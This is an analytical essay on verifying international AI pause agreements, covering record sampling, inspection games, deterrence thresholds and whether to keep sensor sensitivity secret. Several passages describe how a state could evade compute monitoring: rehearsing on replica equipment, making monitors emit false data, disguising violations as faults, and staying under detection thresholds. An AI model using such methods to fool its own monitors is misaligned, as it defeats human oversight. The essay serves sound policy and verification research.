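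Sampling only makes it likely that the verifier will draw a violating record. The verifier must still recognize the violation. If its test misses half of all violating records at random, doubling the sample to about 600 compensates. But if there is a 50 percent chance that the evader has a universal method, a disguise that passes the test every time, the probability of detection cannot exceed 50 percent, even if the verifier examines every record.

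Baker and colleagues also discuss false declarations that are inconsistent at only a few points. If three records out of a million are inconsistent, 300 random samples have less than a 0.1 percent chance of including one. They suggest that a better defense in such cases is a test that uses few enough resources for the verifier to apply it to every part of the record.

Above all, the records have to be complete. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes taps on every wire that carries information between a computing cluster and the outside world, so that an operator cannot leave anything out of the records undetected. But the paper does not cover undeclared computing. A verifier could examine every record from every declared data center and still learn nothing about a hidden one. For declared sites, compute accounting offers a partial check on completeness.

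### Rehearsing an evasion

An evader might improve its chances by practicing first. Cankaya acknowledges that it could secretly test evasion methods on replicas of the verification equipment and then use only the methods that proved reliable. Owning replicas would not necessarily look suspicious. Baker and colleagues want both sides to examine the designs of monitoring devices and take some of the devices apart, so that each can be sure they contain no hidden means of espionage. A state planning to cheat could present much of its preparation as this kind of inspection.

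However, even many successful rehearsals may not rule out a high risk of detection. If a method escapes detection in 100 trials on a replica, the evader can be 95 percent confident that the chance of detection is below 3 percent per trial. If each trial represents a month of operation, the risk over two years could still be as high as about 50 percent. To be equally confident that the two-year risk was below 10 percent, the evader would need about 680 undetected trials. That may be practical for electronic equipment, which can run many trials automatically.

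Rehearsing against people is not practical. No state can build a replica of a rival's intelligence service or find out in advance whether an engineer will have second thoughts after a year. Suppose rehearsal let an evader defeat all three technical layers, but each of the three personnel layers still had an independent 30 percent chance of detecting the violation. The scheme as a whole would still have a 66 percent chance of detecting it. If the state also controlled the informants so well that the personnel layers succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 30 percent.

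Cankaya thinks the evader's task would still be hard even with replicas. The evader would have to get past every layer at once, each time, using a flaw that open red-team exercises had failed to find. It would also have to make the monitors produce convincing false data rather than just disable them, because the verifier would notice if their reports stopped.

This reply is persuasive as long as the replica differs from the real system in ways the evader does not know about. If the copy is exact and the method works on it every time, repeating the method adds little risk unless something changes between attempts. Random sampling, new inspectors, equipment updates and sensors with secret detection thresholds all provide some of that variation. A scheme with fixed, fully published procedures would lose much of the benefit that the formula predicts.

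The evader could also practice on the real system, with violations small enough to be mistaken for faults. Cheating might cause a record to fail a check, but Cankaya notes that a cosmic ray flipping a bit or an error in the evaluation software could too. If the verifier dismisses each failure as a fault, the evader can keep trying without penalty, like the computer intruder who has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts.

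The verifier can limit this by counting failures over time. Suppose an honest data center averages ten unexplained failures a month, and the evader's trials add five more. A month with 15 or more failures would happen by chance about 8 percent of the time, so one such month is weak evidence of evasion. Over a year, the verifier would expect about 120 failures from an honest data center, give or take 11, and the 180 expected with the evader's trials would almost never happen by chance. The verifier has to know the normal rate, and Cankaya calls for testing beforehand to identify the typical false alarms and their causes. An evader could inflate the rate during those tests, so the verifier would do better to measure it on equipment it controls.

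## When the risk of detection deters cheating

Verification can deter cheating without catching anyone. If a state expects to lose more from discovery than it would gain from a secret project, it has no reason to start one, even if the project would probably escape notice. Deterrence can therefore require a much lower chance of detection than a verifier would want for catching violations. But if the gain from cheating is large enough, deterrence can require a higher chance of detection than any verifier is likely to achieve.

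### The break-even probability

Let *G* be what a state gains by cheating undetected and *L* what it loses if the verifier detects the violation, both compared with what it would have by complying. Let *p* be the probability that the verifier detects the project in time to deny the state its gain. The expected value of cheating is

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*

which is negative, so that cheating is a bad bet, when

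*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

Suppose discovery would cost a state $10 billion. If a secret model is also worth $10 billion to it, any detection probability above 50 percent deters cheating. If the model is worth $90 billion, nine times the loss, the probability must be above 90 percent. If it is worth $990 billion, 99 times the loss, the probability must be above 99 percent.

A verifier with an independent chance of detecting cheating every month might achieve even 99 percent detection. Over a two-year project, a monthly chance of 2.8 percent adds up to 50 percent, and 17.5 percent adds up to 99 percent. But if there is a 20 percent chance that the evader has one method that defeats every layer, detection is limited to 80 percent. That would not deter a state that stood to gain more than four times as much from cheating undetected as it would lose if caught. The scheme would not deter a state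 that knew it had such a method, whatever the penalty.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition and then adds false alarms, which make compliance less attractive because an honest state may suffer too. If an honest state faces a probability *a* of a false alarm that would cost it *F*, the requirement rises to

*p* > (*G* + *aF*) / (*G* + *L*)

Suppose a party would gain $10 billion by cheating undetected and lose $10 billion if caught. The probability of detection needed to deter cheating is then 50 percent. If a party that complies also faces a 20 percent chance of a false alarm that would cost it $5 billion, complying is worth $1 billion less on average, and the required probability rises to 55 percent.

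*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause frontier AI development. In this model, deterring cheating requires a much lower detection rate than reliably catching it. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances while the other keeps pausing, the cheater gets 3.2 and its rival gets 0.6. If the rival detects the cheating in time, it resumes development and both race. The gain from undetected cheating, *G*, is therefore 0.7, and the loss from being caught, *L*, is 1.5, so a detection probability of about 32 percent is enough to deter. A country that cheated anyway would still have about a 68 percent chance of avoiding timely detection. A verifier that wanted to hold that chance to 10 percent, perhaps because it feared a reckless opponent, would need to detect 90 percent of violations.

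### How much a lead in AI is worth

To calculate these payoffs, Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 to each country and that control of advanced AI is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one breaks out alone. The assumed chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Gan presents these numbers as illustrative and acknowledges that no evidence guides the values of survival and control.

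The table puts other values into the same formulas. Only the first figure, 32 percent, is Gan's own result.

| Value of control (survival = 1) | Detection needed if racing is dangerous, as Gan assumes | Detection needed if the risk of catastrophe is 10% whatever happens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32% | 67% |
| 40 | 66% | 97% |
| 400 | 70% | 99.7% |

When racing is dangerous, a bigger prize raises both the gain from cheating and the loss from getting caught, because the race that follows discovery might destroy the prize. As the prize grows, the required chance of detection levels off at about 70 percent. When racing adds no danger, a cheater that gets caught loses only the money it would have saved by pausing, and the required chance of detection climbs toward certainty. Detection must therefore be most reliable when a state believes that AI will give the winner decisive power and doesn't fear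 the race. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper about chips that could enforce agreed rules, reaches a compatible conclusion from a simpler model. An agreement is more stable the less it adds to a defector's chance of winning and the more it reduces the risk of catastrophe.

The prospect of a decisive advantage from AI could also prevent countries from reaching an agreement. Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative* that some nuclear agreements rested partly on parity and mutual vulnerability. If a large enough lead in AI is durable and decisive, the country that holds it has little reason to accept monitoring that would weaken it.

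The opposing view is that a secret project would be too small or too slow to gain much. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a "Plan A" in which the United States and China pause AI at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040. It estimates that a covert project under this plan would have less than a 10 percent chance of both staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win, and concludes that one would not be worth attempting.

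Slow progress by hidden projects lowers the probability of detection needed to deter cheating. For the state whose prize is 99 times its loss, the required probability falls from 99 to 91 percent if only one undetected project in ten would move fast enough to win, and to 50 percent if only one in a hundred would. But a large enough prize can outweigh a low chance of winning. A state with exactly a 10 percent chance would still come out ahead on average if the prize were more than nine times the loss, even if it suffered that loss in every other case. The conclusion in Plan A therefore depends on the prize being limited as well as on hiding being difficult.

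A reader commenting on the group's blog objected that slowing the United States could be a goal in itself, so China would gain by joining the agreement and running a covert project regardless of what the project achieved. The slowdown would give China a reason to sign, but a weaker reason to cheat. China would also benefit from the slowdown if it complied, and would probably lose that benefit if it were caught cheating, so the slowdown adds to *L* in the condition.

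*AI 2040*, a forum post that criticizes Plan A, questions whether Chinese leaders would see the prize as decisive. It puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and leaves open whether such a lead would bring dominance, or whether Beijing would believe that it did. A member of the Plan A team replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. Both could be right about motives for signing, but a verifier would still have very little idea of what *G* is.

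### How much detection the parties will pay for

A country will not spend more on monitoring than it gains from the agreement. In Gan's example that gain is 1.5, the difference in payoff between mutual restraint and a race. Spending all of it on monitoring would, at the assumed price, buy about a 49 percent chance of detecting a violation within a year. That is more than the 32 percent needed to deter cheating, but if the stakes required 60 percent, the two countries would do better to let the agreement fail.

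The margin shrinks as the pause goes on. The weaker country begins six months behind and would initially need 12 months of secret work to catch the paused leader. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, so after two years of compliance it would need only 5.7 months. Detection is useful only if it comes within that period. By 18.9 months, the chance of timely detection falls to 32 percent even with the most monitoring that either country would pay for, and it keeps falling after that. Halving the price of monitoring extends the limit from 18.9 to 31.8 months, while doubling the price rules out the agreement from the start. Plan A's five-year pause would outlast either limit, though Gan finds that shared safety research can also extend the time available.

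### When the verifier chooses how often to inspect

The condition treats *p* as fixed, but in practice a verifier decides how often to inspect based on how likely the other side is to cheat, and the other side decides whether to cheat based on how often it expects inspections. Inspection games are mathematical models of this contest. The survey *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces them to 1960s arms control analysis and describes their later use in auditing and environmental monitoring.

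Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation study, considered an inspector with a fixed number of inspections, fewer than the number of events that could be inspected. Under a nuclear test ban, for instance, the inspector might be able to investigate only some of the tremors that seismometers record. von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, sets out the solution. Suppose the verifier has one inspection to use in two months, and the evader can see when it happens. The evader loses 1 unit if caught and gains 1 unit if it succeeds.

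An inspection in the first month leaves the evader free to cheat in the second. The verifier should therefore inspect in the first month with probability one third, and otherwise save the inspection for the second. If the evader cheats at once, it has a one-third chance of losing 1 and a two-thirds chance of gaining 1, for an average gain of one third. If it waits, the verifier has used up the inspection with probability one third, and the evader's average gain is again one third. Any other probability would raise the average gain from one of these plans. With three months and one inspection, the best probabilities of inspecting are one quarter in each of the first two months and one half in the last.

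Inspection also costs money, which a verifier would rather not spend on a state that is complying. This invented game includes that cost. An inspection costs the verifier 1 unit and always detects cheating. A violation does 12 units of harm to the verifier if missed and 2 if caught. The state gains 4 units from cheating if it isn't caught and loses 1 if it is.

| | State complies | State cheats |
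|---|---|---|
| **Verifier inspects** | Verifier −1, state 0 | Verifier −3, state −1 |
| **Verifier does not inspect** | Verifier 0, state 0 | Verifier −12, state +4 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the verifier always inspects, the state complies, so the verifier stops inspecting to save money. The state then cheats, and the verifier starts inspecting again. The only equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on by changing its own, is for both to choose at random with particular probabilities.

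Each side's probability has to leave the other with nothing to gain by changing its behavior. If the verifier inspects with probability *q*, the state's expected payoff from cheating is 4(1 − *q*) − *q*, which equals the zero it gets from complying when *q* is 80 percent. This is *G*/(*G* + *L*) again. If the state cheats with probability *r*, the verifier's expected loss is 1 + 2*r* if it inspects and 12*r* if it doesn't, and these are equal when *r* is 10 percent.

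If the state's penalty rises from 1 to 4, the inspection rate that makes cheating worth zero falls from 80 to 50 percent. The cheating rate stays at 10 percent because it depends only on the verifier's costs, which haven't changed. The chance that the state cheats undetected therefore rises from 2 to 5 percent.

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, proved this result for a game between motorists and the police. Heavier fines discourage speeding at first, but the police then find fewer offenders and patrol less, until speeding is as common as before. Tsebelis uses the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating a thinking opponent as part of nature. Rewards for good behavior have the same effect as penalties in this model, so offering a state extra benefits for compliance would also reduce inspections and leave cheating unchanged. Cheaper inspections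 do reduce cheating. If an inspection in the example cost 0.5 instead of 1, the cheating rate would fall from 10 to 5 percent.

The result holds only if the verifier gains nothing from the penalty itself. Avenhaus analyzes ticket checks on Munich's public transport, where the operator keeps the fines. The equilibrium share of fare dodgers equals the cost of a check divided by the fine, so doubling the fine halves that share. A state that benefited from sanctions on its rival would similarly have a reason to keep inspecting, but also a reason to make false accusations.

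People do not behave quite as the theory predicts either. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) reports an experiment with 196 participants, in which some could steal money from one another and others could pay to catch them. Heavier punishment led to less inspection, as predicted, but it also reduced theft. Participants learned only slowly how to respond to each other. Governments would have far fewer rounds to learn from, so an AI agreement might remain out of equilibrium for years.

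### Announcing the inspection rate

The verifier can avoid the 10 percent cheating rate by publishing its strategy in advance and committing to it. *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game* (Maschler, 1966) points out that only the inspector can do this, because the other side has promised to comply and cannot openly threaten to break its word.

In the original game, suppose the verifier announces that it will inspect with a probability just above 80 percent and the state believes it. The state's expected payoff from cheating is then slightly negative, so it always complies. The verifier inspects about as often as before, but its average loss falls from 1.2 to 0.8 because the state no longer cheats. Von Stengel proves that in a broad class of such games, the inspector does better by announcing the inspection rate it would have used anyway.

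Announcing the inspection rate also makes penalties useful again. With the heavier penalty of 4, the verifier can announce a rate just above 50 percent, and its average loss falls to 0.5. The state still complies, and inspections burden both sides less often.

Keeping to the announced rate is difficult because each inspection looks like a waste of money once the state is complying reliably. A verifier that quietly cut back would return both sides to the earlier game. Von Stengel imagines using a roulette wheel or similar device to decide, with a verifiable probability, whether to inspect. For data centers, the parties could write a rate into the agreement, pay for the inspections in advance and select the sites by public random draw. Announcing the rate would not reveal which site will be inspected next or how faint a signal the verifier's instruments can detect.

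A fixed quota of inspections weakens the method. In von Stengel's version with several periods, the state complies as long as the verifier has inspections left and cheats once they run out. Under an agreement that allowed ten visits a year, the state could cheat after the tenth visit without risking another inspection that year. A constant chance of inspection every month would avoid this problem, but the number of inspections each year would be uncertain.

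Avenhaus extends the idea to false alarms, which rule out an equilibrium of steady compliance in the ordinary game. If the state always complied, every alarm would be false and would harm both sides, so the verifier would do better not to look. But a verifier that can commit itself can announce a test just sensitive enough to make cheating unprofitable. The state then complies, although some false alarms still occur.

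### Who does the calculating

These models assume a state might cheat on an agreement it has ratified, because no one can show that compliance is in the state's interest without working out what it would get by cheating. Avenhaus reports that officials and political scientists often object to this assumption.

The assumption that a state is a single decision-maker is harder to defend. Suppose that a national government would gain as much from cheating undetected as it would lose if caught, so that a 50 percent chance of detection should deter it. A security agency inside that government might receive full credit for a secret model but count only a tenth of the loss from sanctions, which would fall mostly on exporters. Deterring the agency would require a 91 percent chance of detection. A company acting without its government's knowledge might have similar incentives, unless its managers expected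 to go to prison if caught.

Officials also act on their own estimate of the detection probability. If a verifier can detect 80 percent of violations but an overconfident agency puts the figure at 30 percent, the agency may cheat and probably get caught. The verifier would then have detected the violation but failed to deter it. Uncertainty about the sensors could make the agency's estimate too high or too low.

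Deterrence also requires that detection actually lead to the loss *L*. If half of all detections brought no response and the project continued, even certain detection would not deter a state whose gain was slightly larger than its loss. In Gan's game, the threat is credible because a country that discovers cheating gets 1.0 by resuming development and only 0.6 by continuing to wait. Plan A relies on a harsher threat, in which each side can destroy the other's computing power but would lose its own as a result. The *AI 2040* post doubts that governments would use this threat as intended, because experts would disagree about whether a dangerous violation had happened.

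### When each side suspects the other

A state may also cheat because it believes its rival is already cheating. Gan notes that mutual racing remains an equilibrium even when monitoring is good enough to support mutual restraint, since neither country wants to be the only one waiting.

Under Gan's payoffs, and assuming that each side has the same chance of detecting the other, the more a country suspects its rival of cheating, the higher the risk of detection it must face to keep complying. A country sure that its rival is complying must face a 32 percent risk. The required risk rises to 42 percent if the country thinks there is an even chance that its rival is cheating, and to 74 percent if it thinks the chance is 90 percent. If it is certain that its rival is cheating, even certain detection does not make it strictly prefer to comply.

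*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to artificial superintelligence, argues that suspicion is the main problem and temptation a minor one. It models the race as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, with winning alone so dangerous that each state prefers mutual restraint. If the payoff for a secret breakout in Gan's example were 2.0 instead of 3.2, it would be below the 2.5 for mutual restraint, and a country that trusted its rival would comply without any monitoring. A country with doubts should comply as long as it was more than 44 percent confident that its rival was complying too. The paper concludes that verification can be imperfect, because it only has to raise confidence above a critical level that is always short of certainty. The more the two sides prefer mutual restraint to a race, the lower that level is.

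Monitoring would then matter most for reassuring honest states, and false alarms would do harm beyond the cost of investigating them. In Gan's original game, if a false alarm raised a country's suspicion of its rival from 50 to 90 percent, the detection risk needed to keep that country compliant would rise from 42 to 74 percent.

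## Keeping sensor sensitivity secret

Whether the risk of detection deters an evader depends on what the evader believes about the verifier's sensors, which the verifier influences by what it publishes. Maschler showed that an inspector can gain by announcing how often it will inspect. But revealing every other detail of the monitoring could be a mistake.

A verifier could hide the existence of a sensor, such as an informant or an unfamiliar kind of satellite. It could disclose that it has sensors but hide where they are. It could reveal a sensor and its location but hide when the sensor takes readings or which readings the verifier will check. Or it could hide only the detection threshold, the weakest signal that the sensor can distinguish from background.

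Some of these secrets are much easier to replace than others. A verifier can draw up a new sampling schedule overnight, but an evader that learns how a satellite finds hidden data centers may be able to suppress the signal permanently. Thresholds fall in between. A sensor's engineering limits how faint a signal it can pick up, and improving on that limit may take years, but above it the verifier can choose how strong a signal must be to raise an alarm. A lower setting catches smaller violations but produces more false alarms.

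### A threshold the evader has to guess

Suppose a sensor detects any violation involving more than 1,000 chips. An evader that knows this threshold will stay just below it and face no risk of detection, so the size of the penalty makes no difference.

Now suppose the evader knows only that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 20. The chance that the sensor detects a violation of scale *s* is then *s*/20. If the evader gains *s* when it escapes detection and loses 10 when it does not, its expected gain is

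*s*(1 − *s*/20) − 10(*s*/20) = *s*/2 − *s*²/20

which is highest when *s* is 5. The evader halves the scale of its violation, and its expected gain falls from almost 10 to 1.25. If the loss is 20, the expected gain becomes −*s*²/20, which is negative at every scale, so the evader does not cheat.

The whole reduction comes from the evader's uncertainty, since secrecy does not improve the sensor. If its true threshold is 10, it would still miss a violation of scale 5. Secrecy also means that the penalty again affects the evader's decision.

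Secrecy works only if the evader believes that the sensor might be extremely good. If its spies report that the threshold lies between 8 and 12, it does best to operate just below 8, and no increase in the penalty will push it lower. Secrecy also restrains an evader less when it gains more from cheating. If each unit of scale is worth 10 instead of 1, and the loss is still 10, the evader's best scale is 9.5. It then cheats almost as much as it would if it knew the threshold, but it runs a 47.5 percent risk of detection that knowing the threshold would have let it avoid.

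A secret threshold also loses value once the evader has tested it. An evader that operates at 5 for a month without any response has learned that 5 is probably safe. The table extends the example to a year-long project. The evader gains *s* in each month that it escapes detection. If it is detected, it loses 10, gains nothing for that month, and the project ends.

| The threshold | Evader's best monthly scale | Evader's expected gain over the year |
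|---|---|---|
| Known to be 10 | Just under 10 | Almost 120 |
| Secret, but fixed all year | 9.6 | 55 |
| Secret, and redrawn at random each month | 2 at first, rising to 5 in the last month | 6 |

If the threshold is fixed, the evader faces a large risk in the first month and none in the other eleven. Changing the threshold every month keeps the evader at risk all year. The verifier could also make a test less informative by delaying its response, but the response might then come too late to stop the evader from benefiting.

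### What the evader has to know

A sensor cannot deter an evader that doesn't know it exists. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, illustrate this problem with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if the country is attacked. The machine works, but it deters nobody because the Soviets have not yet told the Americans about it.

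Some military capabilities stop working when an opponent learns about them. In the 1960s, the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, but kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make their submarines quieter. A spy ring revealed the secret, the Soviets developed countermeasures, and the United States needed years to regain some of its lost tracking ability. Green and Long conclude that every way of handling such a capability has a drawback. Hiding it gives up deterrence, claiming it without evidence may not be believed, and demonstrating it helps the opponent develop a countermeasure.

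They suggest weighing how unusual a capability is and how easily the opponent could counter it before revealing it. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air-defense communications. Other sources could supply similar intelligence, and the Soviet air-defense forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their procedures. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long 2019) likewise finds that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability if they might be able to duplicate it and the rival may be unable to respond. By this standard, a verifier could talk openly about commercial satellites that spot large construction sites, but should say nothing about a single well-placed engineer who supplies information.

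A state may also be able to reveal what a capability does while hiding how it works. According to Green and Long, the United States appears to have done this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviets learn that the aircraft were effective while feeding them false technical information. In 1988 the CIA found that the Soviets had a better idea of the threat, but saw no evidence that they had built a system to counter it. The naval strategist James Holmes similarly recommends disclosing what a weapon can do and withholding the technical data (*Article Review 145*, 2020, a review of the later Green and Long article).

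A verifier might announce that it would probably detect a hidden cluster of 5,000 chips, without saying how. It should be more careful about deceiving others than an air force, because it may have to persuade other governments that an accusation is true.

Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure*, a framework for long-term military competition, points out that a rival that only partly understands a capability may spend money on countermeasures to it. Incomplete disclosure by a verifier could also raise an evader's cost of hiding in this way, making verification more defense-dominant even if some of the sensors the evader prepared for did not exist.

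### What silence suggests

A verifier that has an excellent sensor and mainly wants to keep violations small would prove how sensitive the sensor is. In the one-period example with a loss of 10, suppose the true threshold is 2. The evader operates at 5 if the verifier says nothing, but drops to just under 2 if the verifier proves the threshold. An evader could therefore take silence as a sign of a poor sensor.

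If the evader assumes that a silent verifier has the worst possible threshold, 20, then every verifier with a better threshold gains by proving it, and secrecy disappears. Economists call this "unraveling". In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) build their model on the related assumption that a state will already have revealed any information whose disclosure helps it.

But unraveling can also stop partway. Suppose verifiers with thresholds below 5 reveal them, so the evader takes silence to mean a threshold between 5 and 20. Its best choice is still 5, because a larger violation adds more risk than it is worth and a smaller one gives up a safe gain. A verifier with a threshold of 12 then prefers to stay silent, since revealing it would encourage the evader to go up to 12. Silence limits the violation to 5, but the verifier loses the chance of catching anyone, because an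 evader at 5 now runs no risk. If the loss is 20 and the evader draws no conclusion from silence, it does not cheat at all, and even a verifier with a perfect sensor gains nothing by revealing its threshold.

Both outcomes are self-confirming, so a lot depends on how the evader interprets the verifier's silence. The evader is less likely to assume the sensors are weak if the verifier has another obvious reason to keep quiet, such as fear of countermeasures. Coe and Vaynman cite research by David Lindsey and Branislav Slantchev showing that a state may conceal its military strength for this reason even when doing so leads to war. A verifier can also adopt a policy, before it knows how well its sensors work, of never commenting on them. The evader then can't learn anything about a particular sensor from the verifier's silence.

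Secrecy also makes proof difficult, because a convincing demonstration may reveal the method. Daley proposes that a panel trusted by both sides, or one with the necessary security clearances, could test sensitive monitoring methods and publish only its conclusions and ranges of uncertainty. A published range would also preserve some of the uncertainty that deters evasion. An evader told that the threshold is between 0 and 20 would know that even a small violation might be detected, but not how large a violation would be safe.

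### Evidence from policing

Police forces face a similar choice about whether to announce where they are patrolling. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares this with a school's choice of whether to tell students exactly what an exam will cover. The best policy depends on how expensive monitoring is and how much effort learning takes. When detection is expensive, it can be better to announce where the police are.

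Suppose ten companies each run a data center, and a verifier has enough equipment to monitor two of them fully. A company gains 1 by cheating undetected. If the verifier keeps the equipment's locations secret, each company faces a 20 percent risk of being caught if it cheats. That risk deters all ten companies if being caught means a loss of 10, but none of them if the loss is only 2. In the second case, the verifier would do better to announce the two monitored sites, which would at least deter those two companies.

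Partial secrecy works even better. If the verifier announces that the two monitored sites are among a named group of five, each of the five faces a 40 percent risk, which is enough to deter them all even when the loss is only 2. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) reaches a related conclusion about policing, that occasional periods of especially intense surveillance can be part of the best strategy for minimizing crime.

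This works only if the ten companies decide separately. A government that controlled all ten data centers would move the forbidden work to one of the five the verifier left out. Announcing locations therefore makes more sense for a regulator dealing with competing companies than for a verifier dealing with a state.

These calculations assume that people treat a vague risk like a precise one of the same average size, but often they don't. Calford and DeAngelo, in *Ambiguity and enforcement*, model a driver choosing between two roads and police deciding how to divide their patrols between them. To reduce crime, the police should hide the division from people who dislike uncertainty and reveal it to people who like it. In the paper's laboratory experiment, enforcers made close to the best possible choices, given the attitudes to uncertainty that potential offenders showed.

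Criminologists have found some evidence that vagueness about the risk of punishment deters people when the risk seems low but encourages them when it seems high. Tax researchers have also found that many people overestimate a small chance of an audit and evade less than they otherwise would. A verifier with a low detection probability would therefore gain more from secrecy than one with a high probability, which might do better to publish its detection probability.

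The evidence comes from decisions very different from a government's. For instance, Barnum and Nagin (2021) studied how 1,147 experienced drivers responded to videos of a car speeding on a highway in *Ambiguity and legal compliance*. A state considering a secret AI project would have far more at stake, and its intelligence service would be working to reduce its uncertainty. Attitudes within the government would also matter. In the threshold example, officials who assumed the sensor was as sensitive as it could be would not cheat at all.

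### Secrets that leak

The submarine case shows how relying on a secret can go wrong. A leak can do the most harm while the verifier is unaware of it. In the year-long example, a verifier that draws a new threshold every month might believe it is limiting the evader to a scale between 2 and 5. If a mole reports each new threshold to the evader, the evader can operate just below it every month, at an average scale of about 10, and the verifier will see nothing unusual.

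Cryptographers limit this kind of damage by assuming that the opponent knows everything about a system except the key. This rule is called Kerckhoffs's principle, after the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should not depend on keeping the system secret, since the enemy might capture it, and that its users should be able to change the key whenever they liked. Replacing a compromised key takes minutes, rather than the years it can take to replace a compromised system. Publishing the design also lets outsiders look for flaws.

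Holmes warns that a weapon may perform badly or fail if its users never practice with it under realistic conditions. Too much secrecy can harm a sensor in the same way, because a sensor that nobody outside a small team has tried to defeat could have flaws its owners have never noticed. Green and Long add that very few officials know all of their own government's secret capabilities, and those who do are usually senior and very busy. A diplomat negotiating a limit on training might therefore not know how small a violation the intelligence agencies can detect.

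For AI, a published monitoring method is the equivalent of a public cipher, and a secret sampling schedule is the equivalent of the key. In Cankaya's design, which takes this approach, the evader may know exactly how the network taps work and still not know which records the verifier will choose for sampled recomputation. The verifier can make that choice after the records are fixed, so no schedule has to exist beforehand that someone could steal.

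A detection threshold is only partly like a key, because the verifier can change the alarm setting at any time, as in the last row of the table, but cannot quickly change the faintest signal the sensor can detect. The verifier should therefore assume that the evader already knows this limit or soon will. If a violation just below the limit would be intolerable, the verifier needs a more sensitive sensor, because secrecy would protect it only until the limit leaked.

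### Using what a secret sensor finds

A verifier may give away a secret by using the evidence it has collected. Carnegie and Carson call this a disclosure dilemma in *Secrets in Global Governance*. If a state publishes evidence of a violation, other countries may help to punish the violator, but the publication may also reveal how the state obtained the evidence, which lets others evade the same method in future.

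In 1978, the United States had clear indications that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons program. American officials recognized that publishing the information would help other countries act against the program, but they withheld it. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States instead released photographs of the Soviet missiles, which built support for President Kennedy and damaged Soviet credibility. The following year, the director of the CIA reported that the disclosures had made it harder for the United States to collect intelligence.

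The damage depends on what the disclosure reveals. Suppose the verifier in the one-period threshold example announces that it has detected a violation of scale 5. Other potential evaders learn that the threshold is between 0 and 5, and with a loss of 10, none of them would then expect to gain by cheating at any scale. Revealing that a sensor is sensitive therefore strengthens deterrence, but revealing how it works may let evaders defeat it. A verifier would like to publish the result and keep the method secret, but the accused state will demand to see the evidence. Carnegie and Carson regard removing only the sensitive details as a poor solution.

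They also identify situations in which there is no dilemma. A state may learn that a satellite is watching its nuclear facilities but be unable to afford to move them underground, or it may already have known about the satellite. The first situation could apply to large data centers, which would be expensive to move.

Their main solution is an international organization, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, that can receive intelligence, analyze it and act on it without releasing it widely. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) conclude from data on nuclear intelligence that better protection of secrets at the agency led states to share more and reduced the number of suspected nuclear facilities, though other changes during the same period may have contributed. An AI verification body with similar protections could use a confidential tip to choose a site for inspection,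 then publicly cite only what the inspectors found.

The arrangement gives more influence to states with large intelligence services, because they decide what to share. Other members have to judge accusations without seeing all the evidence. A state under inspection might reasonably suspect that its rivals were choosing the targets.

### Why the inspected state wants to examine the instruments

Unlike the owner of a spy satellite, a verifier in cooperative monitoring needs the inspected state's permission to keep its instruments' capabilities secret, because the instruments are in that state's buildings. A power meter that can detect forbidden training might also reveal when a laboratory starts a new experiment or how often its computers fail. If the verifier will not say how sensitive the meter is, the inspected state has to assume that the meter can detect almost anything.

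Coe and Vaynman argue that this conflict is the main reason states so rarely agree to limit arms. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. No agreement is possible if the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating exceeds the maximum that the monitored state can safely allow.

Leaving out the discounting of future gains, their condition for deterring secret arming is

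(λ + τ(1 − λ))*S* ≥ λ*B* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the most the agreement can offer the state for complying. *B* is how much better off the state would be with the new weapons than under the punishment for cheating, and *k* is the cost of the attempt. In the model, success quickly becomes known, so a state that succeeds also loses its reward.

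Suppose *S* is 20, *B* is 50 and *k* is 1. If a secret attempt has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, the verifier needs at least an 11 percent chance of detecting an unfinished one. If the chance of success doubles to 20 percent, the requirement rises to 31 percent. An inspected state that could safely accept at most a 25 percent chance of detection could reach an agreement in the first case but not the second. Faster AI development could prevent an agreement in this way by giving a secret project a better chance of finishing before anyone noticed.

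The historical cases suggest that fear of inspections can block an agreement even when a state has no violation to hide. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The security office that had concealed the programs also protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had reportedly placed its own people in earlier inspection teams. American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence that it was hiding weapons.

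Between the world wars, the naval powers agreed to limit battleships, which spies and newspapers could count without inspections. Limits on aircraft and armies would have required inspections, which Britain resisted partly because they might reveal how little war material it had in reserve.

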